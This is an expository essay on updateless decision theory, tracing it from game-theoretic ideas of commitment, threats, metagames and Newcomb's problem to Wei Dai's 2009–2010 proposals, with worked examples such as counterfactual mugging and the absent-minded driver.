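# Updateless decision theory as a search for the best policy

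## Game theory before 2009: strategies, best responses and commitment

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it works out which plan would have been best to adopt before it learned anything, then keeps to that plan even when later information makes another action look better. Most of the ideas behind UDT are older. They come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from a dispute among philosophers about what makes an action rational.

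### Actions, policies and updating

An action is a single thing an agent does. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Game theorists call a policy a strategy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as a program covering every point at which a player might have to choose, including points that play never reaches.

Suppose a woman looks outside before leaving home and sees either clouds or a clear sky. Her prior, the set of probabilities she assigns before looking, is 30% for clouds followed by rain, 20% for clouds and a dry evening, 10% for a clear sky followed by rain, and 40% for a clear sky and a dry evening. If she carries an umbrella, the evening is worth 6 to her whether or not it rains. If she leaves it behind, the evening is worth 10 when dry and 0 when wet. These values are called utilities, and the expected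 utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

She looks out, sees clouds and updates, which means she replaces her prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what she has observed. Her prior gave clouds a probability of 50% and clouds followed by rain 30%, so the chance of rain is now 60%. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and carrying it has 6, so she carries it. If the sky had been clear, the chance of rain would have been 20% and leaving the umbrella would have had an expected utility of 8, so she would have left it.

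She could also have decided before looking, by comparing the four possible policies. Under her prior, always carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 6, and so does never carrying it. Carrying it only under clouds is worth 7, and carrying it only under a clear sky is worth 5. The best policy is to carry it only under clouds, which leads to the same choices as updating first and then choosing.

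This agreement arises because the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation, and the term for clouds depends only on what she does under clouds. She can therefore maximise each term separately. Updating only divides each term by the probability of its observation, which does not change the ranking of actions. The argument fails if something else in the world depends on the policy as a whole. For example, if another person guessed what she would do under clouds and acted on that guess when the sky was clear, the term for clear skies would also depend on her policy for clouds.

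Game theory deals with choices whose outcomes depend on people who may react to one's plans. The encyclopedia contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. One needs to know only the rock's mass and the slope, but the person may see the kick coming. From the start, the founders of game theory framed it as a choice among policies. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that John von Neumann in 1928 defined games as sequences of moves and then reduced them to a single stage at which all players choose their strategies simultaneously. In this reduced game, each player decides once and then carries out the chosen strategy. The reduction does not address whether a player who reaches an awkward point in the game still has reason to follow that strategy, and much of what follows depends on that question.

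### Chicken, and what an equilibrium takes for granted

Two drivers, Ann and Ben, speed towards each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or go straight. The game is called Chicken, and these are the payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call the drivers' moves simultaneous because neither driver sees the other's choice before choosing. Timing matters only insofar as it affects what the players know. In the encyclopedia's example, one firm commits to a marketing campaign months before its rival does, but their moves are still simultaneous as long as neither knows the other's plan.

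A best response is the action or policy that does best against a given policy of the other player. If Ben swerves, Ann's best response is to go straight, which gives her 4 instead of 3. If Ben goes straight, her best response is to swerve, which gives her 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Without randomness, Chicken has two equilibria. In one, Ann goes straight and Ben swerves, and in the other they do the reverse. Mutual swerving, which gives both drivers 3, is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 1 by going straight instead.

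In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. If Ben swerves with probability q, Ann expects 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q from swerving and 4q from going straight. She has reason to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at q = 1/2. The same calculation holds for Ben, so each swerves half the time and expects 2, and they crash in a quarter of plays.

To check any of these equilibria, we take Ben's policy as known and ask whether Ann can improve on hers, then do the same for Ben. This check doesn't explain how Ann came to know Ben's policy. Myerson describes a Nash equilibrium as a complete prediction of the game, but Chicken has three equilibria, which give conflicting predictions. Ann and Ben could each reason correctly towards a different one and crash. Some theorists read game theory as an account of strategic reasoning, in which a solution must be an outcome that a rational player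 could predict by calculation alone. Chicken is a problem for them because the game looks the same to both drivers, so any argument for Ann to go straight is also an argument for Ben to go straight.

Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. An outside signal can solve it. The drivers could both watch the same coin toss, with Ann going straight on heads and Ben going straight on tails. They would then never crash, each would have an expected payoff of 2.5, and neither would gain by deviating from this plan. Robert Aumann generalised the idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. But somebody has to supply the coin, and each driver has to expect the other to follow it.

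### Schelling: winning by giving up a choice

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) considered bargains in which both sides would prefer any of a range of outcomes to no deal. Each party concedes only if it expects the other not to, and what each expects depends on what it thinks the other expects of it, so that "there is no resting place." People still strike such bargains, and Schelling argued that tactics may settle the outcome when the logic of the situation does not. He singled out one class of tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice." This is commitment, which means fixing one's future behaviour so that later information or incentives cannot change it.

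In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller would accept less, and both of them know this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he is telling the truth when he says he will not pay it. Once he shows the seller the contract, the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

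In Chicken, the equivalent is to get rid of the steering wheel. An article on the website Brewminate (2025) attributes the idea to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who in the 1960s suggested throwing the wheel out of the window once the car had reached high speed, where the other driver could see it. Collins uses the same case in *Strategic moves and commitment* to show how a strategic move changes the equilibrium of a game. Once Ann has thrown out her wheel, she can only go straight. Ben then gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if they crash, so he swerves, and Ann gets 4. Schelling wrote in a footnote that the right of way goes to whichever driver first becomes fully and visibly insured against every contingency, because that driver no longer has any incentive to avoid an accident and the other driver knows it.

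Ann has gained by removing an option and changing nothing else. This could never help in a decision against nature, since an agent can always ignore an option she does not want. It helps here because Ben's behaviour depends on what he believes she can do. Schelling formally equated the power to commit with the power to move first. By the definition of order given above, Ann moves first if Ben knows her action when he picks his own. If he does not see her throw out the wheel, she gains nothing and may be killed.

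Schelling held that a commitment has to reach the other party and be hard to undo. The house buyer's bet fails the second condition if the seller can find the person who took the other side. The seller can offer that person a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, which would make the bet worthless to him. Some parties can also commit more easily than others. A government constrained by public opinion or its legislature can hold a position that a government with full discretion cannot, and a union that faces many other employers can stake a reputation that a firm dealing with only one union does not have.

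He also imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everyone knows it. There the first firm offer wins. Then he made the parties bargain by post, with an offer binding once signed but unknown to the other side until it arrives. Each may now sign before hearing from the other, and if they sign incompatible offers there is no sale. The advantage lies with a party known to be unable to receive letters, because nothing the other writes can deter that party from committing, so the other has to hold back. Ignorance can therefore strengthen a bargaining position, though it wouldn't help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

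A reputation for being unreasonable can also help in negotiations. Kahn remarked in 1962 that a leader who is reckless, or who convincingly pretends to be, has an advantage in negotiating with anyone who feels obliged to be sensible. The remark appears in a Hudson Institute collection of his writings. In 1965 he called this class of tactics the "rationality of irrationality." He did not recommend them to his own side because he thought a democratic alliance could not try to get its way by looking insane. Fontaine (2024), in a historical article, counts Schelling among the most influential analysts of commitment and similarly describes the wider lesson of this literature as the finding that conduct which looks irrational can serve a decision-maker's goals.

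### Threats, and why backward induction rejects them

Unlike throwing away the steering wheel, which fixes a player's action, a threat fixes how the player will react to the other's move, and this raises a harder problem. In a version of Chicken where Ben moves second and sees what Ann has done, he has four policies: always go straight, always swerve, copy her, or do the opposite. If he announces that he will go straight whatever she does, and Ann believes him, she swerves and he gets 4.

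This pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. If Ben always goes straight, Ann can do no better than swerve, and as long as she swerves, Ben's policy earns him 4, the highest payoff in the table. Most people still doubt Ben's threat to go straight whatever she does, and backward induction makes that doubt precise. It starts with the last choice in the game, finds what the player making it would prefer, and works back to the start. If Ann has gone straight, Ben gets 0 by going straight and 1 by swerving, so he swerves. If she has swerved, he gets 4 by going straight and 3 by swerving, so he goes straight. Ann foresees that he will do the opposite of whatever she does, so she goes straight and gets 4, while Ben gets 1.

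The equilibrium in which she yields to the threat exists only because she never tests it. In 1965 Reinhard Selten turned the objection into a requirement, now known as subgame perfection, that the players' policies form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could remain to be played, including parts they expect never to reach. This requirement rules out the equilibrium that relies on the costly threat.

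Schelling agreed with the diagnosis. He defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something in a given situation that one would prefer not to do if the situation arose. Someone who threatens to blow up the room if another person doesn't close the window will not be believed unless he has somehow left himself no choice. Schelling proposed the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to carry out the declared action anyway, as when a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police. Backward induction rules out threats but not warnings. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), reviewing Schelling's ideas in a study of the Cuban missile crisis, give the same two features of a threat: it is a response rule, and carrying it out would hurt both sides.

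In ordinary Chicken, where neither driver sees the other, Ann only needed to commit to an action. Schelling constructed a game in which that is not enough. Ben moves first, left or right, and Ann replies up or down. After left, up gives Ben 2 and Ann 1, and down gives both of them 0. After right, Ann will reply up, which gives Ben 1 and Ann the outcome she likes best. If Ann makes no commitment, Ben goes left, confident that she will choose 1 over 0. She gains nothing by committing to up, since Ben already expects it. She can get him to go right by committing to play down if he goes left and up if he goes right, because left then gives him 0 and right gives him 1. This commitment is a response rule, or response function, which gives a player's action for each action of the other player.

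Carrying out the threat in this game would hurt both Ann and Ben, and it doesn't matter which of them it would hurt more. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their standard 1950s textbook, had treated a threat as plausible only if it would hurt the victim more than the person making it. Schelling replied that a threatened player who is certain the threat is binding considers only his own payoffs. If someone really has arranged to shoot himself unless he gets the last slice of toast, the other person will respond exactly as if he had only threatened to throw his scrambled eggs.

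A threat may need a promise to succeed, and an earlier commitment to ignore threats can defeat it. In another of Schelling's examples, a man with six bullets in his gun holds up twenty others. The twenty can win without losing anyone if they can visibly commit to rushing him unless he surrenders, and to sparing his life if he does. The gunman can defeat this if he can visibly commit to shooting regardless of any later threat. Which side wins depends on who is able to commit and who does so first.

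Commitment is consistent with backward induction. When Ann throws out her wheel, she is making a move in a larger game that begins earlier, and backward induction on that game recommends it. Schelling's players need a contract, an insurer, a reputation or a discarded wheel because they would otherwise change their minds. An agent who could be relied on to keep to the best policy would get the same payoff of 4 without these devices. Schelling's theory did not need to address whether such an agent would be rational.

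### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Howard's metagames

Commitment to an action is of no use at all in the most famous game in the field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this structure in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible bearing on nuclear strategy, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story to make the idea accessible to psychologists. The police hold two robbers and offer each a deal for confessing. To keep silent is to cooperate with one's partner, and to confess is to defect. With the most common ranking of outcomes turned into numbers, the payoffs are these:

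| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The table differs from Chicken only where a player faces a hostile opponent. In Chicken it is better to yield to a driver who goes straight, while here it is better to answer defection with defection. Ann therefore does better by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if he defects. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Ann can work this out without knowing Ben's payoffs or reasoning, whereas in Chicken her best choice depends on what he will do. Both players defect and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

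Ann and Ben still both defect if Ann moves first and Ben sees her move. Defecting is better for Ben whether she cooperates, which gets him 4, or defects, which gets him 2. Ann foresees this and defects. If she removed her own ability to defect, like the driver who throws away the steering wheel, Ben would get 4 and she would get 0. Ben would do better if he could commit in advance to a response function, a rule that sets his move for each move Ann might make. If he committed to copying her, she would get 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. She would therefore cooperate, and Ben would get 3 instead of the 2 he gets without the commitment.

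Nigel Howard, a game theorist, built a general theory out of this observation in his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*. He let the players choose rules for responding to each other, then rules for responding to those rules, and called each of the enlarged games a metagame. Suppose Ann and Ben can each cooperate or defect. A rule for Ann assigns one of her 2 actions to each of Ben's 2 actions, so she has 2 × 2 = 4 rules: always cooperate, always defect, match Ben's action, or do the opposite. A rule for Ben then assigns one of his 2 actions to each of Ann's 4 rules, so he has 2⁴ = 16 rules. If Ann responds to these in turn, she has 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

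At the first level, where Ann chooses a response function and Ben chooses an action, the payoffs are as follows:

| Ann's response function | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Always defect** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Match** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Do the opposite** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, Ann plays "always defect" and Ben defects as well. Matching gives Ben a reason to cooperate, but if he is going to cooperate, Ann does better with "always defect", which earns her 4.

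At the second level Ben no longer chooses a bare action. He chooses one of the 16 rules for responding to Ann's response function. Let him pick the rule of cooperating if Ann matches and defecting otherwise, and let Ann match. Both cooperate and both get 3. If Ann now considers changing her response function, she has to reckon with Ben's reply to the change:

| Ann switches to | Ben then | Ann's action | Payoffs |
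|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | defects | cooperates | 0, 4 |
| **Always defect** | defects | defects | 2, 2 |
| **Do the opposite** | defects | cooperates | 0, 4 |

Any change of policy would leave Ann worse off. Ben can't do better with another rule either, because Ann matches him, so he can only bring about mutual cooperation for 3 or mutual defection for 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore now a Nash equilibrium. Of the 64 possible pairs of policies at this level, three are equilibria. Two produce cooperation, and they differ only in whether Ben would also cooperate if Ann always cooperated. In the third, both players defect regardless, as in the original game.

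The result requires commitment only from Ann. Ben earns more by cooperating if Ann matches his move, and more by defecting if she always cooperates, always defects or does the opposite of what he does. His rule is therefore his best response to each of her response functions, and backward induction would lead him to the same choice at every point. Ann has to show Ben that she matches, and she has to cooperate after he has cooperated, even though defecting would then bring her 4.

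Critics of metagame theory objected that a player who persuades the other to cooperate, by metagame reasoning or any other means, can still do better by defecting, so the original dilemma reappears in the metagame. The prisoners in their separate cells cannot read each other's response functions, and when the detective comes in, each can only talk or keep silent. In *Prisoner's dilemma*, Howard (1976) presented cooperation as an equilibrium of the metagame but called the solution descriptive rather than normative. On that reading, which is fair, the construction identifies which outcomes could be stable among players who anticipate one another's reactions, but leaves open whether a rational player ought to match the other's choice. It cannot choose between the cooperative equilibria and the one where both defect, and it assumes that players can see each other's rules without explaining how.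 Conflict analysis, as described by Ille in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, also starts from the idea that games have stable outcomes that are not Nash equilibria.

In Howard's hierarchy, a player chooses a response function partly for how the choice will affect the other player's rule. This idea is only implicit in Schelling's examples, and Abram Demski made it central to his 2019 account of UDT.

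### Newcomb's problem

Another argument for cooperation did not involve responses at all. It assumes that Ann and Ben are equally rational and in the same position, so Ben will decide whatever Ann decides, just as two good students given the same sum get the same answer. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 2, so Ann should cooperate. J. V. Howard (1988), who is not the Howard of the metagames, traces this argument to Anatol Rapoport in 1966, and adds that Rapoport did not press it hard and later favoured the metagame analysis. Howard calls the argument unusual, and it is, because Ann's choice gives her evidence about Ben without affecting him.

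The physicist William Newcomb devised a purer case of the same difficulty, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. The contents of the boxes can no longer change.

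A causal decision theorist ranks actions by what they would cause, holding fixed everything they cannot affect. The million is either there or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so she should take both.

An evidential decision theorist ranks actions by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that she performs them. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is inside, so she should leave the $1,000.

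With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation gives an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. It favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Defenders of the causal view accept the arithmetic but deny that it measures what matters. They argue that someone who takes both boxes and finds only $1,000 has not lost a million, because the closed box was already empty and she would have got nothing by taking it alone. Their opponents point out that people who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while those who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million. The same disagreement arises over the Prisoner's Dilemma when the two players reason alike, and in 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is itself a Newcomb problem.

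Before the predictor makes the forecast, though, causal and evidential decision theorists would agree. Suppose the woman could sign a binding contract that morning to take only the closed box, and the predictor could read it. The contract would cause the million to be there, so a causal decision theorist would sign it as readily as an evidential one. By the afternoon, the causal theorist would be glad she had signed but wish she could break the contract. Ann is in the same position after Ben has cooperated, as is any bargainer whose threat has failed. The umbrella calculation involved no such conflict, because the weather does not depend on what anyone would do about it. The predictor's move does depend on the woman's policy, so the best policy to have had in the morning no longer recommends the action that looks best in the afternoon. Schelling's remedy would be a binding contract, while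 Dai's was an agent that takes only the closed box without needing one.

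## 2009 and 2010: choosing a whole policy without updating

Dai published his proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often argued about Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had a theory called timeless decision theory, but he had not published it and Dai did not expect him to do so soon. Dai combined ideas from the site's discussions with some of his own. He treated decision theory as a design problem, asking how one should write the decision algorithm of an artificial intelligence.

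### The world as a program

The agent in Dai's proposal is a piece of source code, S, that receives a string of bits, X, and returns an output string, Y. X holds all the agent's memories and sensory data. Dai wanted to know what S should be, so telling the agent to run S would not answer his question. He proposed comparing what would follow if S returned Y on input X with what would follow if it returned some other string, Z.

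The most immediate consequences are for other programs. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with input X, meaning it runs S as one of its own steps, receives Y and uses it. The choice of Y also determines the output of any code that never calls S but always produces the same output as S, or the first bit of that output. Dai called these effects logical consequences.

He then treated the physical universe as a program that runs S inside it, so that preferences about the universe become preferences about how this program runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the world program calls S twice with the same input, so both copies make the same choice. S therefore cooperates, as Rapoport's equally rational players do.

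An agent may not know which program its universe corresponds to. Dai therefore gave S a list of candidate programs and a utility function over their execution histories, the full records of what happens as each program runs. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, a prior over the programs and a utility function for each can represent those preferences. For every possible output Y, S estimates how probable each combination of histories would be if it returned Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

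Dai left two parts of this design open. S cannot work out every consequence of its output, so he gave it a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities, but he did not explain how to build one. He also did not know how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

S never updates. When it receives X, it may find that some candidate programs never call it with X and don't otherwise depend on its output. Their histories will be the same whatever it returns, so it can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero. But a program can depend on what S does with X even if S never observes X in that program, for instance because the program contains someone who predicts S. An updateful agent that had observed X would rule this program out, while S still takes it into account.

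### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's main illustration was a puzzle that Nesov (2009) had posed in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, LessWrong's name for a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

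None of Schelling's devices can help her. She first hears of the game after the toss, too late to sign a contract that would penalise her for refusing. She will never meet Omega again, so she has no reputation to protect.

In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is perfect, she ends up with these amounts:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays when asked** | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
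| **Refuses when asked** | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An updateful agent who has seen heads looks only at the heads column and keeps her $100. Dai's agent pays, because it chooses what S returns on the input "heads", and that output affects both columns. On heads the world program calls S, and on tails Omega works out what S would have returned.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If its predictions are right with probability p, an agent who pays has nothing on heads and an expected 100 + 10,000p on tails, for an average of 50 + 5,000p. An agent who refuses has 100 on heads and an expected 100 + 10,000(1 − p) on tails, for an average of 5,100 − 5,000p. Paying is therefore better when p exceeds 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance. Philosophers later disagreed about whether it is rational to pay once one knows how the coin fell.

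The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* treats the puzzle as a case of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent would commit to one choice beforehand but prefer another when the time comes. Causal and evidential decision theorists change their minds at different moments. Suppose Omega bases its prediction on a detailed scan of the agent. A causal decision theorist would commit to paying before the scan, because the commitment would affect what the scan shows. After the scan she would refuse, even if she did not yet know how the coin had landed. An evidential decision theorist would still commit after the scan, provided she regards her choice as evidence about the prediction, and would refuse only after learning that the coin had landed heads.

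The wiki adds an exception for cases where Omega predicts by simulating the agent, since she may then think she could be the simulation. If she is, the coin has really come up tails, and agreeing to pay would cause Omega to pay the original agent $10,000. If she gives this possibility enough weight and cares about the original's money, she can have causal or evidential reasons to pay while still updating on everything she sees.

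An updateless agent may also carry out threats that backward induction rejects, so UDT drops Selten's requirement of subgame perfection. In the wiki's example, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 10 from a theft and another 20 if she retaliates. If Bob would steal half the time from someone who lets thefts go, she loses 5 on average under that policy. If he would steal only one time in twenty from someone who retaliates, she loses 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 on average by retaliating. Retaliation is then the better policy under her prior, and an updateless Alice follows it even after Bob has stolen from her, when it can only add to her loss. But if Bob would steal from retaliators a quarter of the time, her average loss from retaliating would be 7.5, and she would let the theft go.

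### How an updateless agent learns

Dai's second example shows that an agent who never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. A prediction of 1/2 therefore scores −1, and a correct prediction made with certainty scores 0. The world program calls S before each draw and passes it the colours drawn so far.

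A policy in this game is a function from histories of colours to predictions. One policy is to answer 1/2 every time, which scores −10 over the ten draws. Another is to answer with the proportion of red balls among those left in the urn. In a run that Dai printed, the colours were red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then three whites. The second policy's predictions began at 1/2, 4/9, 3/8 and 3/7, fell to 0 once all five red balls were gone, and scored −7.98 in total. This policy gets the same score for every order of colours, because the 252 possible orders are equally likely and the probabilities it gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, whose logarithm is −7.98.

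No other policy has a better average score, and S can find this one without applying Bayes' rule to any draw. Dai suggested a crude method: generate a random function from histories to predictions, compute its average score over all possible orders of the balls, and repeat this many times. The best functions would make predictions close to those of someone who updated after every ball. An updateless agent ranks policies by the prior, but the policy it chooses can respond to evidence. Here it responds as a Bayesian would because, as with the umbrella, the agent's answer after one history does not affect its score after another.

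### Two copies and the move to whole policies

In February 2010 Dai reported a bug in his theory. Suppose Omega copies an agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

Copy 1 compares S(1) = A with S(1) = B, so it has to judge what each would imply about S(2). It might conclude that the copies always match because they run the same code, in which case both options lead to nothing. Or it might conclude that the copies always differ, in which case both options lead to $10 and it might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

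The copies could still collect the money under the original rule if the agent's mathematical intuition happened to associate success with A on input 1 and with B on input 2. But the rule does not supply that intuition, and a designer who built it in would already have solved the problem for the agent.

Dai's repair, which he called UDT 1.1, has the agent put its input aside and compare whole policies:

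| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | A | A | $0 |
| **Always B** | B | B | $0 |
| **A if 1, B if 2** | A | B | $10 |
| **B if 1, A if 2** | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, and each then looks up the action for its own number. They get $10 for certain, whereas they would get $5 on average if each tossed a coin. This solution depends on the shared code, and Dai had no comparable one for agents whose code and preferences differ.

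A comment under Dai's 2009 post had already come close to this idea. It described a hypothetical creator with enough time and computing power to write a giant table of the best output for every input S might encounter. On receiving X, S would work out what the table's entry for X would be and return it.

The difference between these rules is easiest to see in symbols. Let U be utility, A the agent's action and O its observation, and let E[U | …] be the expected utility, calculated from the prior, on the condition that follows the bar. An agent that observes o then proceeds as follows:

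- **Evidential decision theory:** choose the action a that maximises E[U | A = a, O = o].
- **UDT 1.0:** choose the action a that maximises E[U | S(o) = a].
- **UDT 1.1:** find the policy π that maximises E[U | S = π], then take the action π(o).

The evidential rule conditions on, among other things, the agent having observed o. UDT 1.0 drops this observation and supposes only that the code would return a if it received o. That supposition can matter even in worlds where the agent observes something else. UDT 1.1 instead supposes a particular output for every possible input.

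*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal note by McAllister, shows a practical difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. In UDT 1.0, the mathematical intuition takes an input, an output and a set of execution histories, and returns a probability, so the agent has to calculate afresh for each input. In UDT 1.1, it takes a policy instead of an input and output, so the agent can find its best policy before observing anything and then look up each action. But the search is much larger. An agent with two actions and 20 possible observations has 2²⁰ policies to compare, which is more than a million.

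UDT 1.0 can also make a worse choice because it expects to make it. In an example from the wiki, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent believes that it would choose $10 on the other side with probability q, whatever it does on this side. Choosing $10 is then worth 10q and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so it chooses $10 if q is above 2/3. If it reasons this way on both sides of the coin, with q above 2/3, it chooses $10 on both, as it expected. UDT 1.1 compares "always $10" with "always $20" and takes $20.

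In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* and the discussion below it, the LessWrong user cousin_it (2018) argued that UDT 1.1 has a purpose other than equilibrium selection within a single agent, though it looks like that. In one of his examples, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob separately which of two buttons to press, and the instructions may differ. Both win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other does, so the game has only one equilibrium. Yet if UDT 1.0 has to prove what will follow from its action, it can't work out the payoff. It can suppose that everyone told to press button 1 will comply, but the payoff also depends on what someone told to press button 2 would do. UDT 1.1 avoids this problem because a policy covers both instructions. Another participant replied that an agent reasoning with probabilities would obey anyway,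 unless it thought that its obedience made the other's less likely. The disagreement depends on how the mathematical intuition works, which Dai had left open.

### A game with one player

Most of this can be stated without mentioning source code. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) reduced UDT to a single instruction: choose the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility. cousin_it's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014) expressed the same idea in standard game theory. An extensive-form game is a tree in which play moves from the root along the branches to an end point, which has a utility. At some nodes, chance picks the branch with fixed probabilities. At the others, the player chooses. Nodes that the player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player has to follow the same rule at all of them. The solution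 is the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated from the root.

This tree can represent a predictor as another node where the player decides. In counterfactual mugging, chance first picks heads or tails. On heads, the player decides whether to pay. On tails, Omega simulates her making that decision, so the tree has a second decision node for her in the same information set. If she pays at both nodes, she ends with 0 on heads and 10,100 on tails, as before. According to cousin_it, some readers accept this treatment, while others feel it raises confusing questions about what it means to observe something.

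The two-copies problem becomes a tree in which the same player moves twice, once after seeing "1" and once after seeing "2". These nodes are in different information sets, so her strategy can assign them different actions, and the best strategies do. The one-player game is therefore a model of UDT 1.1.

A tree can be solved mechanically, but the answer can depend on how the tree is drawn. In one well-known problem, a lesion makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. If the lesion occupies the same place in the tree as Newcomb's predictor, the best strategy is not to smoke. AlephNeil drew the lesion as an ordinary chance node, which makes smoking the best strategy, because he thought an agent choosing its own code should disregard any influence the lesion has on that code. One reader liked the explanation but thought that reframing the problem to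 get the right answer "seems like cheating." The complaint is reasonable, because the rule of maximising expected utility does not determine which parts of the world depend on the agent's policy.

### The absent-minded driver

The one-player model also covers a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver's route has two identical intersections. He gets 0 if he exits at the first, 4 if he exits at the second, and 1 if he continues past both. When he reaches an intersection, he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed the other.

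Both intersections belong to one information set, so the driver's policy is a single number, the probability p of continuing. He passes both with probability p², for a payoff of 1, and exits at the second with probability p(1 − p), for a payoff of 4. His expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p), or 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He does better by randomising than by always continuing, which gives him 1, or always exiting, which gives him 0.

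Suppose he sets out with this plan, reaches an intersection and asks which one it is. He reaches the first on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he might give the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. His expected payoff is 4p − 3p² if he is at the first, and p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, if he is at the second. If he weights these by 0.6 and 0.4, the best p is 1/3. But a driver who always revised his plan this way would continue with probability 1/3 at each intersection, and his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

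Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry rejected this calculation. They argued that a driver at one intersection decides only what to do there and takes his behaviour at the other as given. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, continuing and exiting are each worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Dai, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), asked why they needed this more complicated criterion when the driver could recompute the original plan at each intersection and follow it. He pointed out that a choice can pass their test without being the best plan. If the driver cannot randomise, no choice passes, even though always continuing is then the best plan.

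UDT gives the same answer as the original plan. In Dai's program, S receives a random string at each intersection and returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings. It never calculates the probability that the driver is at the first intersection. Dai admitted in the discussion that he found this unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

Some theorists still think that this probability should guide the driver. A commenter on Dai's post let it vary with the policy, as 1/(1 + p). The expected payoff is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. The commenter thought this quantity was right for bets offered separately at each intersection, but that the driver shouldn't maximise it, because it counts a trip that reaches both intersections twice although the trip pays only once. Milano and Perea offer two ways to resolve the puzzle. In one, the driver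 considers in advance at which exits he might be absent-minded, and the conflict between plan and action disappears. In the other, he updates on seeing an exit and reaches the same 0.53, which they defend by arguing that any other answer exposes him to a series of bets he is sure to lose. The double-counting objection seems right for a driver who cares only about where the trip ends, since continuing with probability 0.53 gives him about 1.28 per trip, against 1.33 for the original plan.

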